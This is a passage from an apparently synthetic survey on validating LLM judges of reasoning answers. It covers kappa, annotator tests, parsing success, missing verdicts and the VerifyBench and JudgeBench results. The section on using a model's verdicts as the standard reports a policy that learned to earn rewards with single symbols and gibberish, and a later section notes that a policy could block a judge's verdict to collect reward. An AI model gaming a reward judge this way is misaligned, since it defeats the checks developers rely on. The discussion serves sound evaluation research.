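To compare judges, they average ρ_f over all annotators. They prove that a judge that always gives the majority label scores a perfect 1 on this measure, so the best possible judge under the test is one that predicts the majority label, even when that label is wrong.

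GPT-4o passed the test on six of ten datasets with the suggested allowances and no worked examples in the prompt. None of these datasets involved checking an answer against a reference. The tasks included labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews and scoring skin lesions, on which people often disagree.

The allowance of 0.2 is too generous for reasoning answers. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 responses and the judge gets 10 of them wrong. Against each expert, the judge ties on 90 and loses on 10, so ρ_f is 0.90 and ρ_h is 1.00. The gap of 0.10 is within the allowance and the p-value is below 0.001, so the judge passes against all three experts. If 90 of the 100 responses are correct, the program that always prints YES also passes.

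Something similar happened in the paper's own data, where annotators rated whether summaries were consistent with their source and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small open model, gave similarly lopsided scores and passed on this criterion. Other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and did much worse. Over the whole dataset, Mistral-v3's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues see this as a form of alignment that correlation misses, and in an appendix they offer a way to reweight for imbalanced labels. But a model that mostly gives the most common score is of little use for catching bad responses.

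The test is still a good way to use individual votes, provided the allowance, ε, is small and the sample includes enough wrong responses. Calderon and colleagues accept any value of ε that researchers can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. With ε below 0.05, though, the four models they examined failed on all but one of the datasets. They also allow researchers who know the task well to act as annotators, so the five authors' votes in Zhao and colleagues' study would qualify.

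### Comparing a judge with the spread among people

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) asked whether an LLM judge would stand out in a group of human annotators. They tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets. Many of the answers came from models that had first searched a collection of documents. Three professional annotators scored every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Before the main work, the annotators had to complete a pilot of 350 tasks and reach 80% accuracy. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801.

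The judges had to pass two checks. The first was a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 of the 54 achieved. But a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low can still have a perfect correlation, so the second check used kappa. Han and colleagues calculated the judge's kappa with each annotator, averaged the three values, and expressed the result as a z-score:

z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ

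Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between the human annotators. They called the 23 judges with z between −1 and 1 "human-like" and the four with z above 1 "super-consistent".

The comparison with individuals is sound, but these categories are less reliable than they look. Three annotators form only three pairs, so σ is calculated from just three numbers. The published z-scores also don't match the formula. One Qwen3 model has a kappa of 0.780, which is 0.021 below the human average of 0.801, but its z-score is −0.04, almost exactly average. The paper explains that the human average varies with the judge in the group, so different judges' z-scores are measured from different averages.

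The four super-consistent judges have kappas between 0.804 and 0.813, at most 0.012 above the human average. With about 2,000 answers, sampling error alone gives each kappa an interval of roughly ±0.02 to ±0.03. Han and colleagues suggest that such judges may be more reliable than individual people, or may be ignoring subtleties that people legitimately disagree about. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. But as the earlier calculation shows, a judge that was always right would also count as super-consistent if people's mistakes were independent. "Human-like" is therefore an odd target for a judge of correctness, because a human-like judge is wrong as often as people are.

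A good result here is also weak evidence of how a judge will handle unusual responses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of the super-consistent judges, accepted content-free responses more often than any other judge in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### Responses with more than one defensible label

Sometimes annotators disagree even though both labels are reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy. Suppose a question asks why a bridge collapsed, and the reference answer names metal fatigue and poor maintenance. If a response explains the fatigue in detail but never mentions maintenance, one annotator may accept it because it gets the main cause right, and another may reject it as incomplete.

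Adding more annotators doesn't solve this problem. A majority vote still gives a contestable response a single YES or NO label, so a judge that gives the other defensible label appears to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 500 responses are contestable and the majority vote on each could equally have gone either way. A judge that is right on all 450 clear responses will still disagree with the majority on about 25 of the others. In a balanced sample, its kappa will be about 0.90. Another judge could reach the same kappa by matching the majority on every contestable response and accepting 25 plainly wrong answers. Only the second judge would be dangerous as a training reward, but there is no way to tell which judge that is from the majority labels alone.

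The annotators' individual votes can help show which of a judge's disagreements are errors. Disagreements on unanimous responses are probably errors, but if most fall on responses that split the annotators 3–2, many are probably matters of interpretation. Researchers can also ask annotators to mark every label they would accept, and count the judge as wrong only when its verdict is outside that set. Unlike a forced choice between YES and NO, this shows which responses are contestable.

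Clear rules can remove some of the ambiguity before labelling begins. In their prompt for checking page regions, for example, Feng and colleagues tell the judge how to label an answer when a model marks too large an area. If the model marks a whole table when the evidence is one row, the label is "covered", but if it marks a whole list when the evidence is one bullet point, the label is "imprecise". Either case could reasonably have been given the other label. Such rules improve agreement, but part of that agreement then comes from following the same convention.

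When the reference answer is short and mathematical, few responses should be contestable once the rules cover units, rounding and incomplete answers. Long reference answers leave much more room for interpretation. Zhao and colleagues report a single kappa over both kinds of question, which doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

### Using a model's verdicts as the standard

Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers often check one or two judges against people and then use a model's verdicts for everything else. Zhao and colleagues had people label 500 responses, but treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the "gold standard" for all 2,500. Huang and colleagues also treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard for an evaluation set of 8,000. They checked GPT-4o against two people on 200 responses from each of five datasets, and the kappas ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. The general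 science dataset was one of the two at 0.91, but the 8,000 come only from four mathematics datasets.

Huang and colleagues don't report how well their two annotators agreed with each other, but GPT-4o's agreement with them gives a rough lower limit. Whenever the annotators disagree about a response, GPT-4o must disagree with one of them. If all three accepted similar shares of the responses, an average kappa of 0.93 between GPT-4o and the annotators means the annotators' kappa with each other was at least about 0.86, so the labels were reasonably consistent.

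When GPT-4o's labels are the standard, another judge loses credit for being right where GPT-4o is wrong and gains credit for making the same mistake. Suppose GPT-4o has a kappa of 0.90 with the true labels of a balanced sample, so that it is wrong on 5% of responses. A judge that is always right will have a kappa of 0.90 with GPT-4o and will rank below an exact copy of GPT-4o, which will have a kappa of 1.

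A judge that agrees closely with such labels could still have a wide range of error rates. A judge with a kappa of 0.91 against the same GPT-4o labels disagrees with them on 4.5% of responses. Its own error rate is 0.5% if it is right in all of these cases and 9.5% if it is wrong in all of them, so its kappa with the true labels could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the judge that agreed best with GPT-4o, at 0.92, had a kappa of 0.88 with people, lower than two judges that had agreed less with GPT-4o on the larger sample. These gaps could be sampling error, but researchers rank judges by differences of this size.

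Labelling mistakes can also pass into new judges through training. Zhao and colleagues trained their judges on 160,000 responses labelled by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, plus 20,000 opening sentences that they labelled NO themselves. A new judge does not necessarily inherit every weakness of the model that labelled its data. An earlier judge, trained only on the 160,000 responses, accepted content-free responses 1.1% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. But wherever Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct mislabelled a response, the new judge was trained on a wrong label, and testing it against a related model could miss the resulting mistakes.

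The risk is greatest when the responses change after the human check. During training, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 questions at each checkpoint and compared its verdicts with the rewards from the judge used for training. In one run the two diverged, which exposed the problem that the policy had learned to earn rewards with single symbols and gibberish. The comparison worked because GPT-4o rejected those responses, but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepts some other content-free responses. If the policy had learned one of those instead, GPT-4o could have accepted more responses as the rewards rose, and the problem would have gone unnoticed until a person read the responses.

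## What does parsing success measure, and what happens to outputs that cannot be parsed?

Parsing success is the share of a judge's outputs from which a program can read a verdict. It does not measure how often those verdicts are right or cover the earlier step of finding the final answer in the response.

Most grading rules count a response as wrong if the model stops before giving an answer, so NO is the correct verdict. But if the judge stops before giving a verdict, we learn nothing about whether the response is correct.

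### Finding the answer in the response

A judge that reads the whole response, as in Zhao and colleagues' set-up, can pick out the wrong number and return a wrong verdict that still parses. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses separate model calls instead. One model answers the question, a second copies the final answer into a JSON record (a format of named fields that programs can read), and a third compares the copied answer with the reference without seeing the working. This makes it easier to tell which step went wrong, but the copying prompt has no value for a response that broke off early, although it provides "ABSTAIN" for a model that declined to answer.

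How answers are extracted can matter a great deal. MedVision is a benchmark in which models take measurements from medical images, and its published scores count an answer only if it appears between two fixed tags. The developers had a second language model re-read every response from 18 models, as described in MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*.

| Task | Responses | Readable by the pattern matcher | Readable after re-reading |
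|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours and lesions | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% |

On tumours and lesions, the share of Llama-3.2-11B's responses with a readable answer rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. After the increase, the model nearly always gave a measurement, but the percentages don't reflect how accurate those measurements were.

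The second model sees neither the image nor the correct answer, and it has to quote the sentence where it found the measurement. A program looks for the quotation in the original response and takes the digits from there, so the second model can't introduce a number of its own. The second model can only add answers that the pattern matcher missed. About 0.4% of responses remain undetermined because the second model's output was unusable too.

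Without checks like these, a second model may supply verdicts that the original text doesn't contain. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) used three language models to read other models' analyses of whether code was vulnerable. When an analysis had a verdict line, the readers nearly always agreed with it. About 5,200 analyses had no such line, yet the readers reported a verdict for 99.7% to 99.8% of them. Some of those analyses may have made their conclusion clear in other words, but the scores depended on which reader the researchers used.

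Rule-based checkers have to parse answers as well as find them, and part of the wide spread Xin found between checkers came from settings alone. The two configurations of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the library's default setting. A paper that names the library but not its configuration therefore omits much of what determined its scores. Xin's percentages don't translate directly into benchmark scores, because models don't produce all these rewrites equally often. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

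Xin also separates rejecting an answer from returning no verdict, and calls the share of inputs that receive a verdict "coverage". One checker, which tries string, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn, returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites but accepted every one of those. Another returned a verdict on all of them and accepted 95.2%. The first needs a better parser and the second needs better rules, and an overall acceptance rate would hide the difference. (The first checker also has a fault that the rewrites couldn't reveal. Its numerical tolerance is so loose for large numbers that it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000.)

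### Reading the verdict

The main prompt in Zhao and colleagues' study requires a YES or NO with no explanation or punctuation. Two of the specialised judges they tested use longer formats. General-Verifier reasons first and then writes "Final Decision: Yes" or "Final Decision: No", while Omni-Judge writes a short report with TRUE or FALSE under a heading. A single word is the easiest to parse, but it leaves no room for written reasoning. Letting a judge reason before its verdict changes how many wrong answers it accepts, and also creates more ways for the verdict to be missing.

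The number of parseable outputs depends on the parser as well as the judge. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges choose between two responses or declare a tie. The parser accepts "Response A" and "A/B/Tie: B", where the judge copied the list of options before choosing one. It rejects a copied list with no choice, two conflicting decisions, and any output longer than 10,000 characters. The benchmark reports strict compliance with the format separately from the share of valid verdicts, since a judge can give a clear verdict in the wrong format.

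JSON makes parsing easier, but a program that checks only the syntax can miss failures. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that some judges returned valid JSON with nothing in it. Refusals also need their own category. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates them from malformed outputs and counts how often a judge answers one version of a prompt but refuses another with the same meaning.

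The most damaging parser errors may not lower the parsing success rate. In the first run of *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge appeared to mark 190 of a small model's trivia answers CORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and none INCORRECT. The parser had searched for CORRECT first, which also matches INCORRECT, so it parsed every output but recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The researchers noticed because they had already read transcripts in which the model was plainly wrong. The same mistake is possible with YES and NO, since a search for "no" also matches "notation". Counting how often each verdict occurs and reading a few dozen raw outputs would catch most errors of this kind.

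### High parsing success with poor judgement

Zhao and colleagues report parsing success of 100% for fourteen of their fifteen judges and 99.8% for the other, General-Verifier. The fourteen include Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model whose kappa with the human labels is 0.10. In a balanced sample, that means agreeing with people about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The parsing rates rule out the possibility that unreadable outputs distorted the kappas. Even for General-Verifier, the missing 0.2% could change kappa by only about 0.004 in a balanced sample, so it doesn't explain why that judge reached only 0.70.

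*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a larger comparison, shows the same thing. It tested sixteen small judges on 64,824 responses per setting, with a program's grading as the standard. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to answer within ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 99.99% of its outputs could be parsed and 77% of its verdicts were right. With up to 8,192 tokens, the share that could be parsed fell to 99.94%, but accuracy rose to 87%.

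Low parsing success is more informative. The five settings in which fewer than 99% of outputs could be parsed had accuracies of 43% to 83%, compared with almost 90% for the best judges. Missing verdicts account for only a small part of the gap. Under the ten-token limit, 94% of Llama-3.2-1B's outputs could be parsed, but only 46% of those verdicts were right, which gave it an overall accuracy of 43%.

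### Judges that run out of tokens

Judges that reason at length can reach their token limit before giving a verdict. Laddha and colleagues could not test three models at the ten-token limit because these models always reason first and would have used all ten tokens before giving a verdict.

Larger token limits don't always prevent this. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of responses and give its verdict at the end, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. About 24% of its outputs had no readable verdict, compared with almost none for Claude Haiku 4.5. Explanations for this prompt usually take a few hundred tokens, so Ayyagari attributes the failures to the model repeating the same text until it reached the limit. The experiment set the model's reasoning allowance to the minimum, which probably encouraged this repetition, so 24% is a poor estimate of the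 failure rate at the model's normal settings.

For the main experiment, Ayyagari switched to constrained decoding, in which the model can only choose tokens that fit a fixed template. The template had a field for the explanation, followed by a field that could contain only A, B or tie. At least 99.8% of verdicts were then valid for every judge on every benchmark. A loop in the explanation could still have used up the limit, so the template seems to have made loops rarer too. Restricting the format can change how a model reasons, so researchers should validate a judge in the format they will use. Because a template makes almost every output parseable, parsing success becomes even less informative about the judge.

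### How missing verdicts change kappa

Suppose people label 500 responses and mark half of them correct. The judge returns a readable verdict on 450 of these, half of which people marked correct, and it agrees with people on 428. Its 22 mistakes are 11 false positives and 11 false negatives. The results depend on how the evaluation treats the other 50 responses.

| Treatment of the 50 missing verdicts | False positive rate | False negative rate | κ |
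|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Count them as disagreements | 14.4% | 14.4% | 0.71 |
| Count them as NO | 4.4% | 14.4% | 0.81 |
| Count them as YES | 14.4% | 4.4% | 0.81 |

With 50 verdicts (10%) missing, the same judge's kappa can be reported as 0.90 or 0.71, depending on how the missing verdicts are treated. Dropping them gives 0.90, close to the best possible case of 0.91, in which all 50 would have matched the human labels.

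Counting missing verdicts as NO adds 25 false negatives here. It also makes the false positive rate look slightly better than dropping them does, because the 25 incorrect responses on which the judge failed count as correct rejections. A judge that never produced a readable verdict would have a false positive rate of zero, as would a checker that crashed on every wrong answer. This is why Xin reports "not applicable" when a checker returns no verdicts at all.

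The effect on kappa also depends on which responses lack verdicts. Counting the 50 missing verdicts as NO would give a kappa of 0.71 if they all belonged to correct responses and 0.91 if they all belonged to incorrect ones, assuming the judge still made 22 mistakes on the rest.

### Why the missing verdicts are rarely a random sample

Dropping missing verdicts is harmless if they are missing at random, but they usually cluster in particular models and on particular questions. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models on questions from VerifyBench and its harder version. Of these verdicts, 94.2% were readable. The smallest model produced more than half of the unreadable ones, failing on 23% of its verdicts. Zhang and Martinez asked for ten verdicts per item and excluded items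 with fewer than three readable ones. When the prompt also asked the judge to rate each item's difficulty, this rule left the smallest model with 79 of 150 items from the easier test.

Failures to extract an answer are also unevenly distributed. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern matcher failed to extract answers from many models' responses. For the 8B version of Llama 3, it failed on at most 0.3% of responses on two sets of school science questions, but on 25.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Dropping those responses would remove far more hard questions than easy ones. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial exams, found that responses cut off by token limits before a final answer came mostly from five open-weight models.

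Ayyagari found no identifiable group of prompts behind the missing verdicts, but the published counts suggest that the missing verdicts were concentrated on certain items. Each item had ten runs, and most items had at least nine readable verdicts. If each run had failed independently with a probability of 24%, only about 27% of items would have had that many. One item failed on all ten runs, which would be extremely unlikely under the same assumption.

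When a judge reasons before answering, the items on which it reaches its output limit are probably often the ones that are difficult for it. It would also be more likely to get those items wrong if it finished, so dropping them would make kappa too high. The size of this problem varies. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which had seven judges give scores from 1 to 10, found failure rates below 3% for every judge and a similar mix of failures on original and altered inputs. Dropping the failures was reasonable because the study compared those two kinds of input.

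### Reporting and handling missing verdicts

Researchers can calculate how much the missing verdicts could matter. Zhang and Martinez recomputed each judge's total error rate (the false positive rate plus the false negative rate) with the unreadable verdicts dropped, counted as YES and counted as NO. The choice changed the total error rate by at most 0.061, and by less than 0.02 for five of the seven judges. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) recomputed a score that requires a majority of judges to approve a solution's reasoning. A judge that uses up its token limit thinking can't approve a solution, so the solution can fail without any judge having rejected it. The paper counted these missing verdicts as approvals, which gives an upper bound on the effect of the token limit.

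Other studies choose one rule for handling unparseable outputs and also report results under an alternative. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) retries the judge once, counts a second failure as a negative verdict, and repeats the analysis without those cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts invalid outputs as wrong but also reports accuracy on the valid ones, and it separates failures of the model provider's service from other invalid outputs. When judges skip different items, *JudgeSense* recomputes the comparison on the items that all of them answered. If a validation study reported the number of missing verdicts under each human label, readers could apply any of these rules themselves.

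In training, developers must either assign a reward to a response that has no verdict or leave it out of the update. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) worried that penalising responses that hit the length limit would bias training, but found that it didn't hold back later improvement and led the model to use fewer tokens. This supports a reward of zero for responses that contain no final answer. The support is weaker when the judge failed, because the response may be correct. If long solutions often exhaust the judge's limit, a zero reward would teach the policy to avoid writing them. A reward of 1 would be worse, since the policy could then earn rewards by writing text that stops the judge from reaching a verdict. Developers can avoid both problems by asking the judge again and leaving the response out if the judge fails a second time, though they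 lose some training data.

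## How closely do judges agree with people on reasoning answers?

The better judges reach a kappa of about 0.9 with people on ordinary answers when they have a reference answer to compare against. In a balanced sample, that means the judge and the person disagree on about one response in twenty. Agreement is lower on responses that other judges have disputed, and it can be much lower when a judge has to choose between two responses without a reference answer.

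### Fifteen judges on 500 responses

Zhao and colleagues compared fifteen judges with the majority vote of their five annotators. The table below lists nine of them. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Multi-sub RM, General-Verifier and the two Master-RMs (Zhao and colleagues' own) were trained specifically to check answers, and the others are general-purpose models from 2024. The last two columns assume that half of the 500 responses were correct.

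| Judge | κ with people | 95% interval | Disagreements in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | ±0.04 | about 23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | ±0.04 | 25 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | ±0.04 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.88 | ±0.04 | 30 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.87 | ±0.04 | about 33 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.81 | ±0.05 | about 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | ±0.05 | 50 |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | ±0.06 | 75 |
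| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.10 | ±0.09 | 225 |

A paired test between two judges uses only the responses on which exactly one of them agreed with people. The paper doesn't report how many there are, but the number is largest if the two judges never disagreed with people on the same response. In that worst case, a judge would need about 15 more disagreements with people than Multi-sub RM, or a kappa about 0.06 lower, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

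The sample therefore supports the conclusion that Multi-sub RM and GPT-4o agree with people more closely than Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B or General-Verifier do, but not a ranking of the seven judges with agreement between 0.87 and 0.91. For example, the gap between Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-32B would be significant only if the two judges shared about 15 of their mistakes.

Small gaps in kappa between judges can be misleading. The 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 had kappas of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.80, but the difference between the highest and lowest amounts to only seven or eight verdicts. That is too small to show that agreement gets worse with size, or that the 7B model did worse because it had written the responses it was grading. On the larger set of 2,500 responses, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, the 7B model did best of the three, at 0.85.

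### VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, built two sets of responses that make it possible to compare ordinary items with disputed ones. For the first set, also called VerifyBench, they took questions from 41 sources covering general, logical and mathematical reasoning. The answers were numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options or short texts. Twenty-two models answered 8,000 questions, and Llama-3.3-70B gave each response a provisional label. People then checked four responses per question, two that the model had labelled correct and two that it had labelled incorrect. At least two annotators checked each question, and a doctoral student settled any disagreement. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. (A separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* (2025), covers mathematics and three sciences,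 and reports agreement of 0.88 to 0.92 between its annotators.)

The annotators could see the provisional labels, which may have influenced them. But Llama-3.3-70B matched only 83% of the final labels when Yan and colleagues tested it as a judge, so the annotators probably overruled it fairly often.

For VerifyBench-Hard, 18 open models generated about 1.45 million responses. Five strong judges graded them, and Yan and colleagues kept only the responses that split the judges three to two. People labelled a sample of these without seeing any model's verdict. The final set contains 291 correct and 709 incorrect responses.

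Zhao and colleagues ran their judges on both sets. The table below gives the accuracy of five judges and adds kappas, which the paper doesn't report. On VerifyBench, where half of the answers are labeled correct, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. On VerifyBench-Hard, kappa can be calculated from each judge's confusion matrix, which can be recovered from the published accuracy and macro-F1 and the 291 to 709 label split.

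| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | κ | Hard accuracy | κ | Correct responses rejected (Hard) | Incorrect responses accepted (Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 (2024) | 95.7% | 0.91 | 88.8% | 0.71 | 30% | 4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 94.2% | 0.88 | 84.3% | 0.57 | 47% | 3% |
| Multi-sub RM (2025) | 95.0% | 0.90 | 82.5% | 0.57 | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 94.3% | 0.89 | 78.3% | 0.45 | 44% | 13% |
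| math-verify (rules) | 67.0% | 0.34 | 76.0% | 0.26 | 78% | 2% |

GPT-4o's accuracy is ten points lower on VerifyBench-Hard than on VerifyBench, and its kappa falls from 0.88 to 0.57. The different proportion of correct responses in VerifyBench-Hard explains little of the drop in kappa, since a judge with GPT-4o's VerifyBench error rates would still have a kappa of 0.86 at that proportion. GPT-4o rejects nearly half of the correct responses in VerifyBench-Hard. Multi-sub RM has the same kappa there, but it rejects fewer correct responses and accepts about four times as many incorrect ones.

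A program that always prints NO would score 70.9%, so math-verify's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The checker accepted only about 65 of the 291 correct responses.

VerifyBench-Hard is a poor guide to how often judges fail on hard questions in general, because the way its questions were selected partly determined the scores. The five judges used for selection split three to two on each question, so either two or three of them were right. Their average accuracy on the set must therefore be between 40% and 60%, however good they are. In Yan and colleagues' results it is 61%, presumably because some verdicts changed when the judges were run again. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the five, so its low kappa is partly due to the selection. The selection also affects the scores of any other judges that tend to make the same mistakes as those five.

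The prompt also matters much more on disputed responses. Yan and colleagues measured 93.2% for GPT-4o on VerifyBench, close to Zhao and colleagues' figure, but their 72.6% on VerifyBench-Hard was 12 points below Zhao and colleagues' result. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the instructions are a more likely cause. Yan and colleagues told the judge to ignore units, symbols and approximation, whereas Zhao and colleagues told it to answer NO when a solution was unclear.

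In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with Qwen2.5-72B. Its accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard was 78.5% with their own prompt and about 63% with Yan and colleagues' looser prompt. The F1 scores imply that it accepted about 14% of incorrect responses with the first prompt and more than a third with the second. The newer gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, did well even with the looser prompt, scoring 95.9% on VerifyBench and 87.9% on VerifyBench-Hard.

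### Kinds of answer that cause disagreement

Liu and colleagues also built VerifierBench, a test made from disputed responses. They started with over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models and discarded those on which three Qwen2.5 judges agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest with several prompts, and people labelled responses still in dispute. The test leaves out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear tolerance.

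GPT-4o averaged 76.4% on this test, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averaged 81.1%. CompassVerifier-32B, which Liu and colleagues trained on data from the same pipeline, reached 90.8%. GPT-4o's lowest score was 63.9%, in mathematics. If about 40% of the mathematics responses were correct, as in the test as a whole, its F1 score implies that it accepted only around a quarter of them. The judges had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, which is a serious handicap when recognising the right answer takes some algebra.

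CompassVerifier-32B loses its lead on two other tests. In Yan and colleagues' results, it tied with gpt-oss-120b for the best score on VerifyBench-Hard and scored 92.6% on VerifyBench, slightly below GPT-4o.

Both studies found that some types of answer are much harder to judge than others. In VerifierBench, multiple-choice answers were the easiest, and formulas, sequences and answers with several parts were the hardest. None of the baseline models had an F1 above 40 on sequences, where every element has to match. On VerifyBench, GPT-4o misjudged 14 of 64 equations. It was right on 87% of answers with several unordered numbers, and on 85% of texts that had to match the reference in meaning rather than wording. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a correct list because its values were in a different order, or rejected an unsimplified expression without checking whether it was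 equal to the reference.

To avoid these mistakes, a judge has to read the question as well as check whether the response is mathematically equal to the reference. If the question asks for an expression to be simplified, Liu and colleagues count an equal but unsimplified answer as wrong. When a reference lists several valid answers to a question that needs only one, a response that gives any of them is correct.

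In an even more awkward case from VerifyBench-Hard, a question asks whether an investigation team had sufficient resources, and the reference answer is "no". The response says that the text doesn't settle the question, then gives "No" as its final answer and adds that there isn't enough information to tell. The annotators marked it correct, so a judge that rejected it would lose a point, even though the response doesn't claim that resources were insufficient.

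*Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a smaller test, Principia VerifyBench, for graduate-level answers such as equations, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. The researchers took 200 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, disagreed. Only o3 had accepted 100 of them, and only math-verify had accepted the other 100. Two people labelled each answer, and the 168 answers on which they agreed became the test.

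On these 168 answers, o3 agreed with people 94% of the time and math-verify 6% of the time, since exactly one of the two is right on each answer. This selection would give math-verify a kappa of −0.86, which does not reflect its usual performance. Of the 93 answers that math-verify accepted and o3 rejected, people rejected 88. So when answers are this complicated, rules can also accept wrong ones, not just reject correct ones, and this weakness is less visible on short answers. gpt-oss-120b agreed with people 95% of the time, but that is only two answers more than o3, too few to show that it is better.

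One can also work out from the published precision and recall that o3 had accepted 25 of the 32 answers the researchers dropped for lack of matching labels, and rejected the other seven. People were therefore much more often divided or unsure about the answers that o3 accepted. If o3 was wrong about many of those, its 94% agreement is too high. It would be 79% at worst, if all 32 were counted against o3.

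Some apparent errors by judges are mistakes in the human labels. Yan and colleagues print four verdicts from a gpt-oss model as examples of failure. In one, the reference answer for the eccentricity of a hyperbola is e ≥ (√5 + 1)/2, and the response gives e ≥ √((3 + √5)/2). The two bounds are equal, since the square of the first is (3 + √5)/2. The judge did this algebra and answered YES, but the human label is "incorrect".

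Another of the four asks for the colour of a lion called Lily when every other lion in the puzzle is yellow. The response says Lily might be yellow but that the text doesn't say so. The annotators marked this correct, but the judge rejected it because it never commits to an answer, which seems at least as reasonable. The best judge disagrees with about 4% of VerifyBench's labels. Label errors like these make it hard to know how much of that 4% a better judge could remove.

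### Choosing between two responses

Judges depend heavily on the reference answer. When Yan and colleagues removed it from the prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on VerifyBench fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, equivalent to a drop in kappa from 0.92 to 0.58.

*Reliability without Validity* (June 2026) reports the largest comparison of judges working without reference answers. It covers 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026 and about 541,000 judgements collected in March and April 2026. All the tests were pairwise: the judge saw two responses and chose the better one. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning for most models that have it, but they allowed two Gemini Pro models 128 tokens of reasoning and did not restrict gpt-oss-120B or MiniMax M2.7. The results therefore mostly describe quick comparisons and could differ with full reasoning.

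Of the three benchmarks, JudgeBench and MT-Bench show the clearest contrast. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, in subjects including mathematics and coding, labeled according to objective correctness. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of conversational responses, labeled according to human experts' preferences. Ranks are in brackets.

| Judge | Released | JudgeBench κ | MT-Bench κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.875 (1) | 0.489 (2) |
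| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.841 (2) | 0.511 (1) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 0.720 (4) | 0.461 (6) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | 0.715 (5) | 0.430 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.606 (9) | 0.457 (7) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.487 (14) | 0.451 (9) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.309 (18) | 0.451 (8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.283 (20) | 0.465 (5) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 0.271 (21) | 0.392 (20) |

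GPT-4o's kappa was 0.90 in Zhao and colleagues' study but is only 0.31 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench requires the judge to work out which response is right, while in Zhao and colleagues' study it only had to recognise a given reference answer. A high kappa on that easier task is no evidence that a judge can check answers without a reference. Across three OpenAI models, kappa on JudgeBench rose from GPT-4o's 0.31 to 0.61 for GPT-5.4, though the three score almost the same on MT-Bench. Judges released since March 2026 may do better still on JudgeBench.

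According to the paper's abstract, a judge's rank can shift by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but Llama 3.3 70B falls 15 places in the paper's table of ranks. Many of the smaller shifts mean little, because fifth and 17th place on MT-Bench are only 0.035 apart in kappa and each estimate is uncertain by about ±0.03. Llama's fall is too large to attribute to this uncertainty. It was level with Kimi K2.5 on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench its kappa is 0.28 and Kimi's is 0.72. A judge can evidently be good at predicting which response people will prefer but poor at telling which one is correct.

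### The 34-to-41-point gap on MT-Bench

*Reliability without Validity* reports as its main result that percent agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The paper attributes the whole gap to kappa's correction for chance. MT-Bench has three labels (first response better, second response better, or tie), and the paper puts chance agreement at about one third.

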